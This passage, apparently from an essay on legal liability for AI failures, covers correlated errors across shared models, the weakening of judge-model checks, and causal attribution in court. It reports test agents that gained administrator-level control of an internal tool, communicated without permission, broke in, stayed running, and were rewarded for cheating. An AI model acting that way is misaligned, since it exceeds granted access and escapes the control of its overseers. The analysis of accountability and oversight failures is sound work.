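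Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of losing data in a given month. If their failures are independent, about 10 will lose data in a typical month, and more than 25 almost never will. Suppose instead that half of the variation in their latent liability comes from a model they all share, which the developer updates every month. The average is still 10 a month, but in half of all months we should expect fewer than one loss, and in about 2% of months more than 100 deployers lose data. A month like that might bankrupt an insurer that could easily pay 10 claims a month.

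The threshold model can handle shared causes, because its inventors designed it for relatives. Deployers using the same AI model are like a very large family. But the calculation assumes that the combined effect of the shared causes follows a bell curve, whereas a single flaw is either present or absent. If each monthly version has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that deletes every deployer's data, the average is again 10 losses a month, but every month has either none or 1,000. Geneticists don't use the threshold model for the equivalent case, a disease that depends mainly on one gene.

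Buying models from different developers helps less than we might expect. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than the researchers' baseline predicted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

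Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would tend to choose the same ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models and still found more agreement than chance would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar structure and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. So a deployer can reduce shared errors by choosing models whose writing differs in structure, but probably can't eliminate them.

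*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Part of the correlation must come from surprising events, which any forecaster would have got wrong.

These correlations weaken safeguards that rely on a second model to check the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those were presumably weak applicants whom any sensible method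 would reject, but when one model underrates a good applicant, the other firms' models may do the same.

Shared models also change who the cheapest avoider is. In the earlier example, the deployer could prevent its own loss for $400,000, while the developer would have to spend $600,000. But if the developer's change protected every deployer, then with just two deployers at risk it would be cheaper than the $800,000 they would otherwise spend between them. A court that looked at one deletion at a time would keep choosing the deployer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party without legal exposure is likely to invest too little in prevention.

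A deployer acting alone has little reason to avoid a shared model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring method can look best to each firm and still leave society worse off than if the firms had made independent mistakes.

### Whether a list of causes excuses companies

Some critics worry that explaining AI failures by many causes lets companies escape blame. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make this argument about the Hugging Face incident in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They object to calling the agents "rogue" because people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits. They want investigators to start with the test environment and management's decisions, because they think starting with the models' behavior risks "building the company's defense for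 it".

People had several chances to stop the agents, which a description of agents that never give up on a task leaves out. The first warning came in May, with early signs of trouble. After a monitoring alert on June 27, staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests. On July 5 another alert showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal tool. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests on July 7, and the break-in began three days later. The company found the last of the models still running on July 29.

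Causal shares would make the problem worse. If the deployer's lawyers persuaded a court to count three more necessary conditions that belonged to other parties, the deployer's Shapley value would fall from one third to one sixth, even though its conduct hadn't changed. The but-for test doesn't have this weakness, because a necessary condition is still necessary however many others there are.

Naming the AI system as a cause can have a similar effect on ordinary people. One participant in the experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues gave the AI system 65% of the fault for deleting data, and saw no reason to blame the company separately "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This is only one participant's answer, but it uses the reasoning the critics fear.

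The argument for a long list is that naming one culprit leaves the other conditions in place. At the rates in an earlier example, 60 of every 1,000 deployers give an agent write access and also keep their backups within its reach. If a court makes one of these deployers pay and that deployer removes the access, the other 59 are still exposed to the same model. Hoffmann similarly warns that remedies aimed only at the AI model could neglect failures of human oversight and harms from how organizations use AI.

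Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues would probably agree with Hoffmann about that, since they object to where investigators start, not to how many causes they find. They are right that management's decisions belong near the top. But they go too far in calling the models' outputs "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans", if that means there is little to learn from the models' behavior. OpenAI made thousands of decisions, and investigators had to study the agents' behavior to learn that impossible tasks and rewards for cheating were among the ones that mattered.

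An investigator can meet most of the objection by recording in the list what people decided and when. For example, "The agents communicated without permission" could become "On June 27 staff learned that the agents were communicating, and let the tests continue." A court can then ask whether that decision was careless.
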